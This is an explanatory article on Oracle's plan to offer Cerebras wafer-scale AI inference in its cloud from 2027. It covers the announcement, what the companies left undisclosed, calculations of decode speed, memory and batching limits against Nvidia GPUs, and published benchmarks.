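# Oracle's plan to offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027

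## What Oracle and Cerebras announced, and the background

On 27 October 2026, Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, and Cerebras Systems, an American maker of AI computers, announced a plan to run AI models on Cerebras machines for Oracle's cloud customers. They plan to open the service in calendar year 2027. Their joint statement was titled "Cerebras and Oracle Team Up to Bring Cerebras AI Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure". Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests, and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) is Oracle's business of renting out computing from its data centres. Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other chip makers cut into many processors, and promotes its computers mainly for how fast they produce text.

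The companies disclosed little beyond the 2027 start. They did not give the number of machines, the price or a list of AI models. Estimates of the service's speed and size therefore have to rely on indirect evidence: the design of the machines, tests of them elsewhere, and the two companies' records and accounts.

The statement came out during AI World, Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas. Oracle (2026) issued another release that day about renting out Google's AI chips. Nellis (2026), in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*, reported for Reuters that Oracle was also expanding its agreement with Nvidia and planning to offer chips from SambaNova Systems.

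### The two companies

Oracle became known for database software, which it still sells alongside business applications, and its cloud arm is now a large supplier of computing for AI. With its results in March 2026, Oracle forecast revenue of $67 billion for the fiscal year ending that May and $90 billion for the year after. This growth requires a lot of construction, and Dina (2026), in *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027*, put Oracle's capital spending in the year to May 2026 at $55.7 billion. On the March earnings call, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that the company had handed over more than 400 megawatts of capacity to customers in a single quarter and had secured more than 10 gigawatts, through partners, for the following three years. The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they can supply because power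 limits how many processors they can hold. Oracle relies on outside designers such as Nvidia and AMD for AI processors, which it installs and rents out to customers.

Cerebras is far smaller than Oracle. Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, founded it in 2016 with four colleagues. According to Contrary Research, all five had worked at SeaMicro, a start-up that AMD bought in 2012 for $334 million. Cerebras sells computers that customers install on their own premises, and it also rents out computing through its own cloud. For years it depended heavily on one customer. The Abu Dhabi company G42 supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. GMT8 Press' *Oracle Corporation (ORCL.US) is certified as a key bargaining chip* describes this figure as one of the main worries for investors when Cerebras first applied to float on the stock market. Cerebras withdrew that application in October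 2025. It floated in May 2026, selling 30 million shares at $185 each and raising about $5.55 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Cerebras gained larger customers in the meantime. In January 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced an agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to deploy 750 megawatts of its systems in stages, beginning that year. An agreement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, followed in March. Dina reports that analysts expect Cerebras's revenue to triple from less than $1 billion in 2026 to almost $3 billion in 2027. Given the company's history, another large customer is valuable beyond the sales it brings. Cerebras shares rose about 9.5% on the day of the Oracle announcement.

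### Inference, tokens and rented chips

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months, using a large body of text. After training, those numbers stay fixed, and each user request requires a new round of computation, called inference.

Language models handle text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. A model responds to a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the hardware can process all the tokens of a 2,000-token prompt in parallel because they are already available. In the second, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A 500-token answer therefore usually takes about 500 successive passes through the model.

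Decode accounts for most of the wait for a long answer. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to decode, and at 1,000 tokens per second it takes half a second. (Both speeds are illustrative, not measured.) The difference is a convenience in a single reply, but it matters more for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and call on a model at each one. Twenty steps of 500 tokens each take 200 seconds to decode at the lower speed and ten at the higher, excluding prefill and the time the agent spends using other software. Oracle and Cerebras base most of their case for the service on the time saved over many steps.

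Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia makes most GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and AI models need much the same thing. Prefill suits GPUs well because so much of its work can be done in parallel. Decode has less parallel work for each user, and several companies, including Cerebras, have built processors with that stage in mind. Nellis described the market for inference chips as more competitive than the market for training chips, where Nvidia dominates.

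Operators can also run the two stages on different machines, which is called disaggregated inference. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration on it. Nvidia systems process the prompts and Cerebras systems generate the output, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). Oracle and Cerebras did not say in their October statement whether OCI would split the work this way.

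Most companies that use AI rent the processors it runs on from a cloud provider, which houses, powers, cools and repairs the hardware. A customer may hire whole machines by the hour and install its own software, reserve a group of machines on which the provider keeps a chosen model running, or send requests to a model that many customers share and pay by the token. A customer that hires whole machines controls almost everything but also pays for idle hours. Paying by the token gives up most of that control and shifts the risk of idle machines to the provider.

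### The statement, claim by claim

*Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud* (Sugue, 2026) is the fullest English account of the statement. The companies named AI labs, enterprises and developers of interactive AI applications as the intended customers, which covers nearly everyone who rents computing for AI. They described the workload somewhat more narrowly, as applications in which response time matters, above all agents that reason at length or work through many steps. The main selling point, speed, would be of little use to a company that processes a million documents overnight.

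The companies said the service was "planned to be available" in calendar year 2027. Some coverage dropped the qualification. ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026), a Russian report based on the Cerebras release, states that the service "will become available" in 2027. The headline of Dina's article also has Oracle offering the computers from 2027, although the article itself says Oracle "plans to offer" them. Oracle could open the service as late as December 31, 2027 and still keep to its plan. Because Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, a launch in calendar 2027 could fall in either of two fiscal years, so its spending forecast for fiscal 2027 may or may not include the Cerebras machines.

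Sugue wrote that the service will sit alongside OCI's current AI infrastructure, including the Dedicated AI Clusters in OCI Enterprise AI. A Dedicated AI Cluster is a group of processors that Oracle reserves for one customer to run or adapt a model. ServerNews described the connection as a partnership that involves those clusters. The difference could matter to a buyer, because Sugue's description suggests that Cerebras inference could be a separate product with its own terms. ServerNews's description leaves open the possibility that Cerebras machines will become another kind of hardware inside a Dedicated AI Cluster. The name "Cerebras Inference on OCI" is weak evidence that customers will send requests to a running model rather than rent the computer itself.

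Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), said customers want hardware that fits the performance needs of each application, and that Cerebras will give them "another ultrafast and deterministic option". Engineers usually call a processor deterministic when its operations take a fixed, predictable time, which would help a developer who has promised users a certain response time. Thiagarajan did not define "deterministic" or attach a number to "ultrafast". He also did not claim that Cerebras machines would be cheaper than GPUs or would replace any.

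Feldman said that every step an agent takes requires inference, whether it is reasoning, checking its work or taking action, so faster inference lets it do more before a user loses patience. This argument holds up, but faster decoding shortens only the part of each step that the model spends producing tokens. It doesn't reduce the time an agent spends waiting for a database or a software test.

### What the companies left out

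A prospective customer or investor would want several further facts, and the companies supplied none of them:

- the number of machines, or the electrical power they will draw
- the value of the agreement and its length
- the generation of hardware (Cerebras's CS-3 already has a successor, the CS-4)
- the OCI regions, meaning the places where Oracle will install the machines
- the AI models that will run on them
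- the price, and whether customers will pay by the token, by the hour or by reservation
- whether Oracle will buy the machines, lease them or house machines that belong to someone else.

In October 2025, Oracle and AMD announced a plan to offer AMD's chips in OCI and named the chip model (the MI450), the initial quantity (50,000) and the quarter in which deployment would start. Oracle and Cerebras did not give the equivalent details a year later. They may not have settled them, or they may have kept them private for commercial reasons.

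Ownership of the Cerebras machines determines who loses money if demand falls short. Nellis wrote that Oracle did not disclose how it would finance "the chip purchases", but that phrase covers the day's agreements in general and does not show what terms Oracle agreed with Cerebras. On the March call, Magouyrk described other arrangements, in which customers bring their own hardware to Oracle's data centres or pay in advance, and said the contracts signed on this new model were worth more than $29 billion. By September, according to Nellis, Oracle was telling analysts that customers were increasingly paying for the chips. A Cerebras machine in an Oracle building could therefore belong to Oracle, Cerebras, a financing company or an AI lab.

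Feldman made the only public remark about the deal's size, in a Reuters interview on the day of the announcement. He called the Oracle agreement "a massive expansion of our customer base of tier-one customers" and said, "We're being deployed in other people's data centers at large scale." Dina noted that Oracle did not say how much Cerebras hardware it would use.

Feldman's remark is weak evidence that Oracle placed a large order. His first sentence is about the customer's standing, and a tier-one customer can place a small first order. His second sentence refers to "other people's" data centres in general and in the present tense, but the Oracle service will not open before 2027, and Cerebras had also signed with Amazon that year. He may have meant that the Oracle deployment will be large, or that Cerebras's deployments are large in total. He also had an obvious interest in a generous description,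 as the head of a newly listed company whose investors, in Dina's account, worried that it was chasing a small niche. Oracle's silence is weak evidence against a large order, since Oracle would have had reasons to publicise a big number and described its expansion with Nvidia that day as "multi-gigawatt".

### Oracle's remark of March 2026

Seven months before the announcement, Oracle appeared to say that it already had Cerebras chips. Magouyrk ended his prepared remarks on the 10 March 2026 earnings call by describing Oracle's infrastructure. "We continually offer the latest in accelerators", he said, ranging from the newest Nvidia and AMD products to "emerging designs from companies like Cerebras" and one other start-up. (An accelerator is a processor built to speed up a particular kind of work, here AI.) All the transcripts name Cerebras, but they differ on the other start-up. One has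 Groq, GMT8 Press has Positron, and others have garbled names that resemble Positron.

Some people took the remark at face value. According to GMT8 Press, Magouyrk had said that Oracle's infrastructure includes Cerebras chips, and Cerebras seemed to have won Oracle as a customer. But in October Thiagarajan said that the agreement "will add" Cerebras to OCI's range in 2027, which makes little sense if any OCI customer could already rent a Cerebras machine in March.

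There are at least three ways to reconcile the two. Magouyrk may have been speaking loosely. "Continually offer" describes a habit of taking up new chips, and he may have named Cerebras as an example of those Oracle would offer later, perhaps with negotiations already under way. Or Oracle may have had a few Cerebras machines in March, for its own tests or a selected customer, with a general service to follow. Or a customer may have placed its own Cerebras machines in an Oracle data centre, under the bring-your-own-hardware contracts that Magouyrk had described a few minutes earlier.

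The first reading has the most support. GMT8 Press reported that later in the same call, Magouyrk cited Cerebras and its rivals as evidence of how much invention was going into cheaper and faster inference, so he seemed to be describing the industry rather than Oracle's own machines. Feldman's description of the October agreement as an expansion of his customer base also suggests that Oracle had not been a significant customer before. Neither point rules out a small trial. The episode is a reason to be careful with executives' use of the present tense, because Oracle named Cerebras among the chips it offers at least nine months before the date the companies later gave for general availability.

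### What an announced plan commits a company to

American securities law treats a phrase such as "planned to be available in calendar year 2027" as a forward-looking statement, a term that covers a company's plans, forecasts and expectations. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings of what might go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Act does not protect false statements of present fact, so Oracle and Cerebras had to have a real plan in October 2026, but they did not promise investors that it would succeed.

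Both companies routinely use this protection. In its second-quarter 2026 results release, Cerebras said its expectations might prove wrong on matters including "the timing, execution and anticipated benefits of customer and partner arrangements". Oracle attaches a standard notice about forward-looking statements to its releases. At the start of the March call, Ken Bond, Oracle's head of investor relations, said the company was "not obligating ourselves to revise" its forward-looking statements in light of later events. If the Cerebras service slipped into 2028, Oracle might therefore not announce the delay, and outsiders might learn of it only when 2027 ended without a launch.

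Oracle and Cerebras have not published their contract. It may contain firm orders, delivery dates and penalties, or it may be little more than an agreement to work together. Oracle's customers gain a right to the service only when they sign a contract with Oracle that names the hardware, the price and a start date.

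## Calculation from the design: why a wafer-sized chip writes text quickly

Oracle and Cerebras gave no speed for their planned service, but the published specifications of Cerebras and Nvidia processors are enough to calculate an upper limit on how fast each can generate text. The limit depends on how quickly the processor can read from memory. To produce one token, it has to read nearly all of the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), and it does very little arithmetic with each. Its arithmetic units therefore spend most of decode waiting for data.

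### How Cerebras builds the wafer

The Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), the processor inside Cerebras's CS-3 computer, is a single square of silicon measuring 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of Nvidia's older H100 GPU. It contains 900,000 working cores, small processors that each run their own instructions. According to Cerebras's *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*, the wafer also holds 44 GB of memory, spread evenly so that each core can reach its own share in a single clock cycle. The total memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second.

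*MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for the WSE-3, describes the cores as a grid of 762 by 1,172. Each core has about 48 KB of its own memory, shares no memory with the others, and exchanges data directly only with its neighbours. These figures fit the company's total, since 900,000 cores with 48 KB each have about 44 GB together. Each core's share of the bandwidth is only about 23 GB per second, less than a laptop's memory supplies, but the wafer is fast because all the cores can read at the same time.

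A GPU keeps most of its data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside the processor. HBM holds much more than on-chip memory, but the data has to pass through a limited number of connections at the processor's edge. Nvidia lists memory bandwidth of up to 576 terabytes per second for a GB300 rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or up to 8 terabytes per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the usable memory at 278 GB per GPU. For its newer Rubin GPU, now in full production, Nvidia lists 288 GB of memory and bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second.

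| Processor | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read all its memory once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 278 GB usable | 8 TB/s | 35 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (CS-3) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (CS-4) | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 0.001 milliseconds |

The wafer's size explains only part of this difference. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so the WSE-3 has about 6,300 times the bandwidth on 57 times the area. That is still about 110 times as much per square millimetre, because the WSE-3's memory is on the wafer itself. This placement limits capacity, and the whole wafer holds less data than the 80 GB of memory attached to a single H100.

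A wafer this large always contains manufacturing defects. Makers of ordinary chips can throw away the bad ones, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported rate of about 0.001 defects per square millimetre, or about 46 per wafer. Each defect disables one core of 0.05 square millimetres, so the estimated loss is only about 2 square millimetres per wafer. On an H100, a defect disables a unit of about 6 square millimetres. Cerebras makes 970,000 cores per wafer, activates 900,000 and routes data around the faulty ones, although the company concedes that a cluster of defects could still ruin a chip.

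### The ceiling for one user

If a processor has to read a certain number of bytes for each token, its memory bandwidth sets a maximum speed:

**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

If a model has 70 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, the weights occupy 140 GB. A GPU that reads 8 terabytes per second can read all of them about 57 times per second, so it cannot give a single user more than 57 tokens per second. The limit is about 137 tokens per second for a Rubin GPU and 150,000 for the WSE-3.

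The model's 140 GB of weights do not fit in one wafer's 44 GB of memory, so the model needs four wafers, each holding about a quarter of its layers (the successive stages of computation that every token passes through). The ceiling for one user is still about 150,000 passes per second, even though four wafers have four times the bandwidth of one. A user's token passes through the wafers in order, and only one wafer works on it at a time, so reading all the weights still takes about 6.7 microseconds.

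Operators often split every layer across several GPUs, which read their portions at the same time and so combine their bandwidth. A full GB300 rack would have a ceiling of about 4,100 tokens per second for the same model, so comparing one wafer with one GPU overstates the wafer's advantage. But GPUs that split a layer have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Kozyrakis (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, found that each exchange must add no more than about one microsecond of waiting, or the extra bandwidth is wasted.

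The ceiling also depends on the model. Storing the weights in 8 bits would double it. A mixture-of-experts model has a higher ceiling than a dense model of the same size because it uses only some of its weights for each token, but the machine still needs room for all of them.

Cerebras could in principle keep a large model in cheaper memory outside the wafer and send the weights in as needed, but *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, shows that this would be far too slow for a single user. For a model of 180 billion weights (360 GB), it assumes that a wafer can receive 1.2 terabytes per second from outside. Each token then takes 300 milliseconds, 14 times as long as on five H100s. Cerebras lists the CS-3's external connection at only 1.2 tera*bits* per second, an eighth of the assumed rate, and at that speed a token would take 2.4 seconds.

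### Why real speeds are far lower

No one reaches the ceiling of 150,000 tokens per second on a wafer. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 840, or about half of one per cent of the ceiling, for a 72-billion-weight model on the older WSE-2, whose bandwidth is similar. The researchers wrote their own software. The model was too big for one wafer, so they ran some of its layers and scaled the result up, which leaves out any delay between wafers.

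Using more of the wafer made decode slower in WaferLLM, which would not happen if bandwidth were the limit. With a smaller model, He and colleagues got 2,700 tokens per second from a grid of 420 by 420 cores and 2,243 from one of 660 by 660, which has nearly two and a half times as many cores. The larger grid had more bandwidth, but data had to travel farther across it.

The distances matter because no core can finish a layer alone. Each core multiplies its own share of the weights, and the cores must then add up their partial results before the next step begins. Data moves between neighbouring cores on a grid, so a signal may need around 1,000 hops to cross the wafer. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange of results takes a microsecond and each layer needs four. A model with 80 layers would then spend 320 microseconds per token on exchanges alone, which limits it to about 3,100 tokens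 per second however fast the memory is.

Crossing between wafers adds more delay. Cerebras says data leaving a CS-3 is delayed by five microseconds. A token that passes through four wafers and returns to the first, where work on the next token starts, makes four crossings, which add 20 microseconds. That is three times as long as it takes to read all the weights, and it would cut the ceiling from 150,000 tokens per second to about 37,500 even if the exchanges within each wafer took no time.

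WaferLLM also lost time to idle cores. Because 48 KB of memory per core is too little to split every layer efficiently over the whole wafer, the researchers assigned different layers to different groups of cores, and each group had to wait for the one before it. They estimated that this cut the use of the chip fivefold. They also found that the cores could not fully overlap reading with arithmetic. Some of these losses come from software and could shrink, but decode will still require a long series of steps in order.

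The bandwidth ratio is therefore a poor guide to the speed a customer would notice. Cerebras advertises roughly 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin but claims at most a 30-fold advantage over GPUs in speed per user, as Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) point out in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How long prompts use up the wafer

The weights are not the only data a model needs. For every token in the prompt and in the answer so far, it also stores intermediate results that it consults when it produces the next token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it. Its size follows from the model's dimensions. Take a model with 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) that are 128 numbers wide, at two bytes per number:

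**2 (a key and a value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token**

That is about 0.33 MB per token, so a 2,000-token prompt needs only 0.66 GB, but 100,000 tokens need about 33 GB. An AI agent can reach that length when it works through a large body of code or keeps a record of many earlier steps.

The four wafers that hold the 70-billion-weight model have 176 GB of memory in total. The weights take 140 GB and leave 36 GB, which is enough for one user with a 100,000-token context. The same space could instead hold 27 users with 4,000-token contexts, at 1.3 GB each. The table shows how many processors the longer context requires, assuming operators could fill the memory completely and store nothing else in it.

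| Users with 100,000 tokens each | Memory needed | WSE-3 wafers | Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 GB | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 468 GB | 11 | 2 |
| 100 | 3,417 GB | 78 | 13 |

Model developers can shrink the cache, for instance by storing each value in 8 bits, but that helps GPUs as well. Xie and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, would need at least about 20 wafers at a context of one million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. They estimated that the larger set would cost more than $20 million and draw one megawatt. They also expect Cerebras customers such as OpenAI to save memory by offering shorter contexts on the wafers than the model allows. A buyer of the Oracle service should therefore check the maximum context as well as the speed.

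Cerebras cannot add memory to the wafer without removing some of the logic. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the two already fill all of its area.

### Why GPUs regain ground with many users

A GPU that reads 140 GB of weights to produce one user's token can use each portion of the weights for other users too before it reads the next, which engineers call batching. Because all users share the same weights, a second user adds only a separate KV cache to read and a little arithmetic, and most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity is otherwise unused.

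Suppose 100 users share one Blackwell Ultra GPU, each with a 4,000-token context. Their caches occupy 131 GB and the model's weights 140 GB, which just fits in the GPU's memory. To generate one token for every user, the GPU must read all 271 GB, which takes about 34 milliseconds. Each user's maximum speed falls from about 57 tokens per second to 30, but the GPU's total rises about fiftyfold, from 57 to about 2,950, so each token costs far less to produce. Batching helps less with long contexts, because the GPU has to read every user's cache separately and soon runs out of memory.

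Batching helps the WSE-3 less than it helps a GPU because the WSE-3 can do less arithmetic for each byte it reads. At 16 bits, decode for one user needs about one arithmetic operation per byte read. An H100 can perform nearly 300 operations per byte read, so much of its arithmetic capacity is idle when it serves one user, and it can batch a few hundred users before arithmetic becomes the limit. The WSE-3 can perform about six. This is an upper estimate, because the stated 125 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) assumes that the chip can skip many zeros, and Cerebras has not disclosed a figure without that assumption.

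Batching is also harder to organise on a wafer. Users' answers finish at different times, so an efficient system immediately fills each vacant place in the batch with a new request. On a GPU, a separate host computer manages this. A study by He and colleagues found that communicating with such a computer takes the WSE-3 about 7,000 clock cycles each time, and that this took up 65 to 78% of the time per step. The simple alternative is to fix the batch in advance and let finished users' places run empty. With just eight requests, that wasted 45 to 68% of the decode computation.

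MeshRT, their own system, builds these decisions into the instructions that each core receives in advance. It produced up to 56 times the throughput of WaferLLM, while each token took less than 10% longer. Much of the wafer's weakness in batching therefore came from software. He and colleagues also calculated that the wafer would have 1.7 to 13 times the throughput of a set of Nvidia H200 GPUs that uses similar power, provided every user gets a fast response. For the GPU figures, they measured a single installation and assumed that its output would scale perfectly to the larger set.

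Kozyrakis, who works for Nvidia, concluded instead that designs that rely on dense external memory, as GPUs do, have a fundamental advantage in throughput per dollar and per watt. The two results are compatible because GPUs are most efficient with large batches, which give each user a slow response and which the MeshRT comparison excludes. For Oracle's customers, the choice depends on how much speed they need. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) makes a similar point about GPUs alone, since any promise of a quick response limits how many requests an operator can batch.

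### Splitting a request between two machines

The wafer's bandwidth is of little use in prefill, because the machine can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens, which makes arithmetic the limit. In WaferLLM's tests, the WSE-2 was up to 22 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100 GPU of the same manufacturing generation for the kind of multiplication that dominates decode. For the kind that dominates prefill, it was faster than the GPU but used more than three times the energy.

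Disaggregated inference gives each stage to the machine that suits it:

1. A coordinating program receives the request and sends the prompt to a GPU or a similar processor.
2. That processor reads the prompt and builds the KV cache for all its tokens.
3. It sends the cache over a network to the decode machine, which already holds its own copy of the weights.
4. The decode machine produces the answer one token at a time and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache.

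The third step adds time that a single machine would not need. The 100,000-token cache is about 33 GB, or 262 gigabits, and takes about 0.66 seconds to send over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. That speed is realistic, since each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack has one 400-gigabit network card, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. The cache for a 2,000-token prompt would take only 13 milliseconds.

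The 0.66-second transfer matters more when decoding is fast. A 500-token reply would take half a second to decode at 1,000 tokens per second, which is less than the transfer takes, but ten seconds at 50 tokens per second, where the transfer would add little to the wait. At the higher speed, an agent that resent the full cache at each of 20 steps would need 13 seconds for transfers and ten for decoding. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by leaving the cache on the decode machine between steps and sending only the additions, but the cache then occupies scarce memory while the agent waits for other software. They can also use several links at once, or send the results for the first layers while the GPU is still working on the later ones.

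The split lets the wafers spend all their time on decode. In July, AMD (2026) and Cerebras estimated from modelling that this would produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as wafers alone. Memory is still a limit, because the decode machine has to hold the weights and every active user's cache.

It also means the operator must guess how much of each kind of work customers will bring. Xie and colleagues warn that the ratio of prefill to decode hardware is fixed at purchase, while demand keeps changing. They note that reasoning models made answers longer, and that agents then began to reuse much of their earlier context, which reduced prefill work. In Nvidia's design with Cerebras, operators can move GPUs to other jobs when there are few prompts, but wafers are less adaptable. Oracle already rents out GPUs on a large scale, so it could probably find other work for spare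 ones, but it would have fewer uses for idle Cerebras machines.

### The CS-4 and the CS-5

Oracle's service may not use the CS-3 at all. In August, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, and said that the first shipments would begin that quarter. Its WSE-3 Turbo is essentially the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Each has 43.2 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth and can exchange 2.4 terabits per second with other machines, both double the earlier figures. The company's table shows sixfold gains because it compares three new wafers with one old one. (It also gives the CS-3 21.6 petabytes per second, slightly more than the 21 usually quoted.)

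For the 70-billion-weight model, the ceiling for one user rises to about 309,000 tokens per second. The shorter delays probably matter more. Direct links between wafers cut each crossing from five microseconds to as little as two, so a token's four crossings can take eight microseconds instead of 20. The faster clock should also speed up exchanges within each wafer. Memory stays at 44 GB per wafer, so the model still needs four wafers, one more than a CS-4 rack contains. The wafer counts in the table of users above also apply to the CS-4.

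Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 has up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, which its specifications do not explain. Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. Bandwidth and power have both roughly doubled, and Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement in performance per watt. The rest of the claimed gain would have to come from something other than the wafer's raw speed, such as larger batches or moving prefill to other machines.

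Cerebras plans to release the CS-5 in 2027, the year in which Oracle intends to open its service. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports targets from a conference presentation of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user or up to three million tokens per megawatt. An operator trades one against the other. The article gives no memory size or bandwidth for the CS-5, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the calculation for it. Kozyrakis concluded in 2025 that speeds above 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms, so it matters which model Cerebras has in mind. Cerebras does not plan to stack dense memory on top of the wafer, which would ease the shortage of space, until the CS-6.

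### Speed, cost and reliability

The bandwidth ceiling was nearly 200 times the speed measured in the WaferLLM test, and nothing in the specifications would have predicted that gap. Only tests on running services can show the speed a customer would get. The calculation is better at showing what the hardware cannot do. A single Blackwell Ultra GPU cannot give a user 1,000 tokens per second from the 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits if it reads every weight for every token, and four wafers cannot hold two users' 100,000-token caches alongside that model.

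The cost of a token depends on the price of the machine and its electricity, and even more on how many users share the machine through the day. A set of 40 wafers costs its owner nearly the same whether it serves three requests at a time or 256. Oracle has not said how it will share the machines among customers, so nobody can calculate a price from a throughput figure.

Reliability is harder still to judge from a design. Spare cores deal with defects that Cerebras finds at the factory, but the specifications don't include a failure rate in use. If a model runs across 20 wafers in sequence and one stops, the whole model stops until the operator repairs or replaces that wafer. According to Xie and colleagues, wafers have been difficult to swap in the field, and Cerebras is working on spare capacity and error recovery. Oracle would need a record of such failures before it could promise customers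 a level of availability.

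## Speed tests: what has been measured

University researchers, a benchmarking firm and Cerebras have published speeds for Cerebras hardware. Much of the evidence concerns gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. Its published speeds on Cerebras machines range from about 1,650 to 3,000 tokens per second for one user. Even the lowest is well above what GPU services usually deliver. However, the tests differ, and few cover cost or energy.

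### Academic tests on wafers and GPUs

WaferLLM (He et al.) compared a WSE-2 with a single Nvidia A100 GPU. Both ran Meta's Llama models with 16-bit weights, and prompts and answers were 4,096 tokens each. With an 8-billion-weight model, the WSE-2 produced 2,480 tokens per second and the GPU produced 78. With a 13-billion-weight model, the speeds were 1,848 and 48. The WSE-2 was 32 to 39 times as fast, but produced only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy.

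A single GPU is a poor comparison for a wafer with more than 50 times its area. In the final version of the paper, He and colleagues compared the wafer with clusters of A100s instead, and its speed advantage fell to between 10 and 20 times. They also lowered their figure for its energy advantage in the multiplication that dominates decode, from 22 times to 16. For whole models, the University of Edinburgh's *Chip and software breakthrough makes AI ten times faster* puts the energy advantage at up to two times.

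He and colleagues later compared MeshRT on the WSE-3 with Nvidia's H200, a GPU now two generations old, using contexts of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows decode speeds when both systems are set up for fast responses. It also shows the wafers' energy efficiency in that setup and when both systems are set up for high total output.

| Model and number of wafers | H200, tokens/s per user | WSE-3, tokens/s per user | Wafers' tokens per joule relative to GPUs, fast response | The same, high total output |
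|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, 2 wafers | 355 | 2,163 | 12.2× | 2.1× |
| gpt-oss-20B, 4 wafers | 393 | 2,770 | 7.8× | 1.3× |
| Qwen3.5 35B, 6 wafers | 243 | 1,085 | 1.6× | 0.54× |
| gpt-oss-120B, 8 wafers | 276 | 1,647 | 10.0× | 1.1× |

The energy advantage depends heavily on the response speed each user gets. With gpt-oss-120B in the high-output setting, the wafers gave each user 564 tokens per second and the GPUs 107, but the two systems were almost level in tokens per joule. With the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, the GPUs were nearly twice as efficient. The GPUs also read prompts faster, processing 9 to 22 times as many prompt tokens in total when both systems were set to favour output, which supports leaving prefill to GPUs.

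The wafer speeds in the table were calculated from partial timings, not measured on a complete service. For the two smaller models, the researchers timed the components on the hardware and added up the clock cycles. For the larger two, they timed parts of the model on two wafers and projected the results to six or eight wafers. They based energy use on the manufacturers' power ratings (27 kilowatts for a CS-3 and 10.2 kilowatts for eight H200s) rather than measuring it. The comparison also assumes perfect scaling, which favours the GPUs.

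The age of the GPUs matters more. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, found that Nvidia's GB300 rack has 20 times the throughput per GPU of the H100 when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, so a current Nvidia rack could cancel the wafers' advantage in throughput and energy at the speeds GPUs can reach. The wafers' advantage in speed per user is safer. Xie and colleagues wrote that Cerebras's speeds, in the thousands of tokens per second, were far beyond the range of the processors they test.

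### Tests of live services

The firm Artificial Analysis sends requests to public AI services and times the answers. Its late-November 2026 results for gpt-oss-120B at the high reasoning setting cover 15 providers, six of which are in the table. The firm's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* calculates the times per task by dividing the number of tokens a typical test task needs by the measured speed.

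| Provider | Minutes per task | Seconds to first token of the answer | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | 6.12 | 2.2% |
| Groq | 3.7 | 5.20 | 4.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | 10.54 | 0.8% |
| Crusoe | 4.9 | 8.79 | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | 19.95 | 11.9% |

Cerebras was more than three times as fast as SambaNova, the second-fastest provider, and about seven times as fast as the median. It also cost the most per task of the 15 providers.

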